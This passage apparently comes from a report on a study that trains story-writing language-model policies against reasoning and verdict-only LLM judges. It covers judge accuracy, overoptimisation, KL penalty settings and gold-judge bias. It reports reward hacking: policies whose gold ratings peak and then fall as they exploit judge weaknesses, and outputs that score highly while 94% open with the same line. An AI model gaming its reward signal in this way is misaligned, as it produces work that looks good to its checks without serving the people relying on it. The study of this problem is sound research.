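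A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Accuracy on human-written stories doesn't measure how a judge handles the unusual stories that a policy writes after hundreds of updates.

Overoptimisation also appeared when a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. The policy's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. In the comparison of policy sizes, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Judges larger than the policy still improved results, especially when they gave only a verdict.

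In these runs with a verdict-only judge, weakening the KL penalty by reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 378 to 1,122. The recorded divergence was below 1 even at the smallest β, so this part of the study provides little evidence about policies that move far from the reference model.

Outputs could get high ratings and still be repetitive. When the policy and the verdict-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the outputs at the peak began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time cannot directly detect that thousands of others open the same way.

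The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the smaller judges, so it may have favoured the policies they trained. Raychev and colleagues checked 80 pairs of stories using another model from that family, with 235 billion parameters. It chose the story from the policy with a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, too close to half to confirm the advantage. Fresh judgements from a model can correct a policy's departures from that model's preferences, but not a fault that the model shares with the policy. Detecting such a fault would take human judgements of stories the policy writes late in training, which the study didn't collect.
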